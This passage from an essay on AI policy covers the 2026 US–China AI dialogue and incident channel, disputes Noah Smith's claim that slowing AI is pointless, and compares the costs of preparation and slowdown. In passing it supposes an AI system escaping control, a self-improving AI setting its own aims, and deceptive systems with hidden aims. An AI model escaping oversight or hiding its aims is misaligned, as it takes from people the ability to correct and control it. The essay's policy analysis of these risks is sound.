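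Abiri's point about leads is a good argument against abandoning ordinary safety rules but a weaker one for a one-sided pause, because a country that is barely ahead can lose its lead within months. Leads also might not stay this short, since a sudden acceleration in AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a lead of years.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue".

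In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move the Chinese government opposed.

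When Xi Jinping and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told the wider summit that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja). Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

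None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or allows inspectors into a data centre. Both governments still face the situation in the first table. But they have accepted several kinds of preparation that don't require either to fall behind, and the incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack by the other. Xi gave up little by making his statement, so it is weak evidence that China would accept inspections. Trump's opposition to global rules is a clearer obstacle, although he has agreed to talks and an incident channel.

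### Whether slowing down is pointless

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people worried about an intelligence explosion are having the wrong debate. If AI starts to improve itself explosively at some level of capability, he thinks developers will reach that level sooner or later. Halving the speed of progress might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one.

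Smith draws on the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the economic and military advantages of automation are too great to resist, and that a country that bans the technology only ensures that someone else gets it first. Smith is slightly more hopeful and thinks governments could slow AI down if they were frightened enough. But he expects safety research to fall behind immediately once an intelligence explosion begins, after which the AI would decide its own aims. He adds that even without an explosion, progress at the current rate would soon produce superhuman AI.

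A delay of a few years could be valuable even if he is right that a permanent halt is unrealistic. The European Union took about five years to turn its proposed AI Act into rules it could enforce, and five years is also long enough to build secure data centres. Two years would be enough for a good deal of safety research. A delay is pointless only if nobody uses it, or if nothing people do beforehand affects how the explosion turns out.

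Smith comes close to making the second claim, and it is the weakest part of his argument. A system that improves itself has to start with some aims, and it starts on computers that somebody owns. Developers who have learned to detect hidden aims may be able to avoid starting the process with a deceptive system. If the weights are secure, fewer groups can start it. These advantages might not last through an explosion, but Smith gives little reason to be sure they would make no difference. If an explosion is inevitable, people have more reason to prepare for it.

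Pausing AI development could add risk. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI might leap forward when the pause ends, and people would have had less practice with intermediate systems. This is especially likely if the pause covers only large training runs, because research on algorithms could continue.

### Preparing without slowing

Preparation is far cheaper than a general slowdown. For example, a public agency with 1,000 technical staff at $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year. If AI would otherwise add 1% to world output next year, delaying that gain by a year would cost about $1 trillion, or 2,000 times as much. Secure data centres would cost much more than the agency, but companies need some of that security anyway.

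Much of this work, such as incident reporting and better security for hospitals, would remain useful if AI progress stalled, but some of the money would be wasted. If no dangerous system ever appears, nobody will need the practised procedure for shutting one down, just as most fire drills are never followed by a fire.

| Objection | Preparing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| People lose the benefits of AI | Hardly applies, and good preparation can bring the benefits forward | Applies fully |
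| Early rules may be wrong | Applies to detailed standards, much less to monitoring and definitions | Applies if the rule limits the wrong thing or nobody can lift it |
| Regulation concentrates power | Applies to emergency authority and to costly requirements | Applies most to a strictly enforced global ban |
| A careless rival takes the lead | Hardly applies, and better security protects a lead from theft | Applies fully unless rivals can verify that everyone is holding back |
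| It will happen anyway | Does not apply | Applies to a permanent halt, less to a delay that people use well |

Safety preparations can slow AI development if they start too late. Suppose a law says that a company may train a certain kind of model only in a highly secure data centre, which takes two years to build. The law causes no delay if the company starts building two years before it wants to train the model, but it causes a two-year delay if the company waits until it is ready to train.
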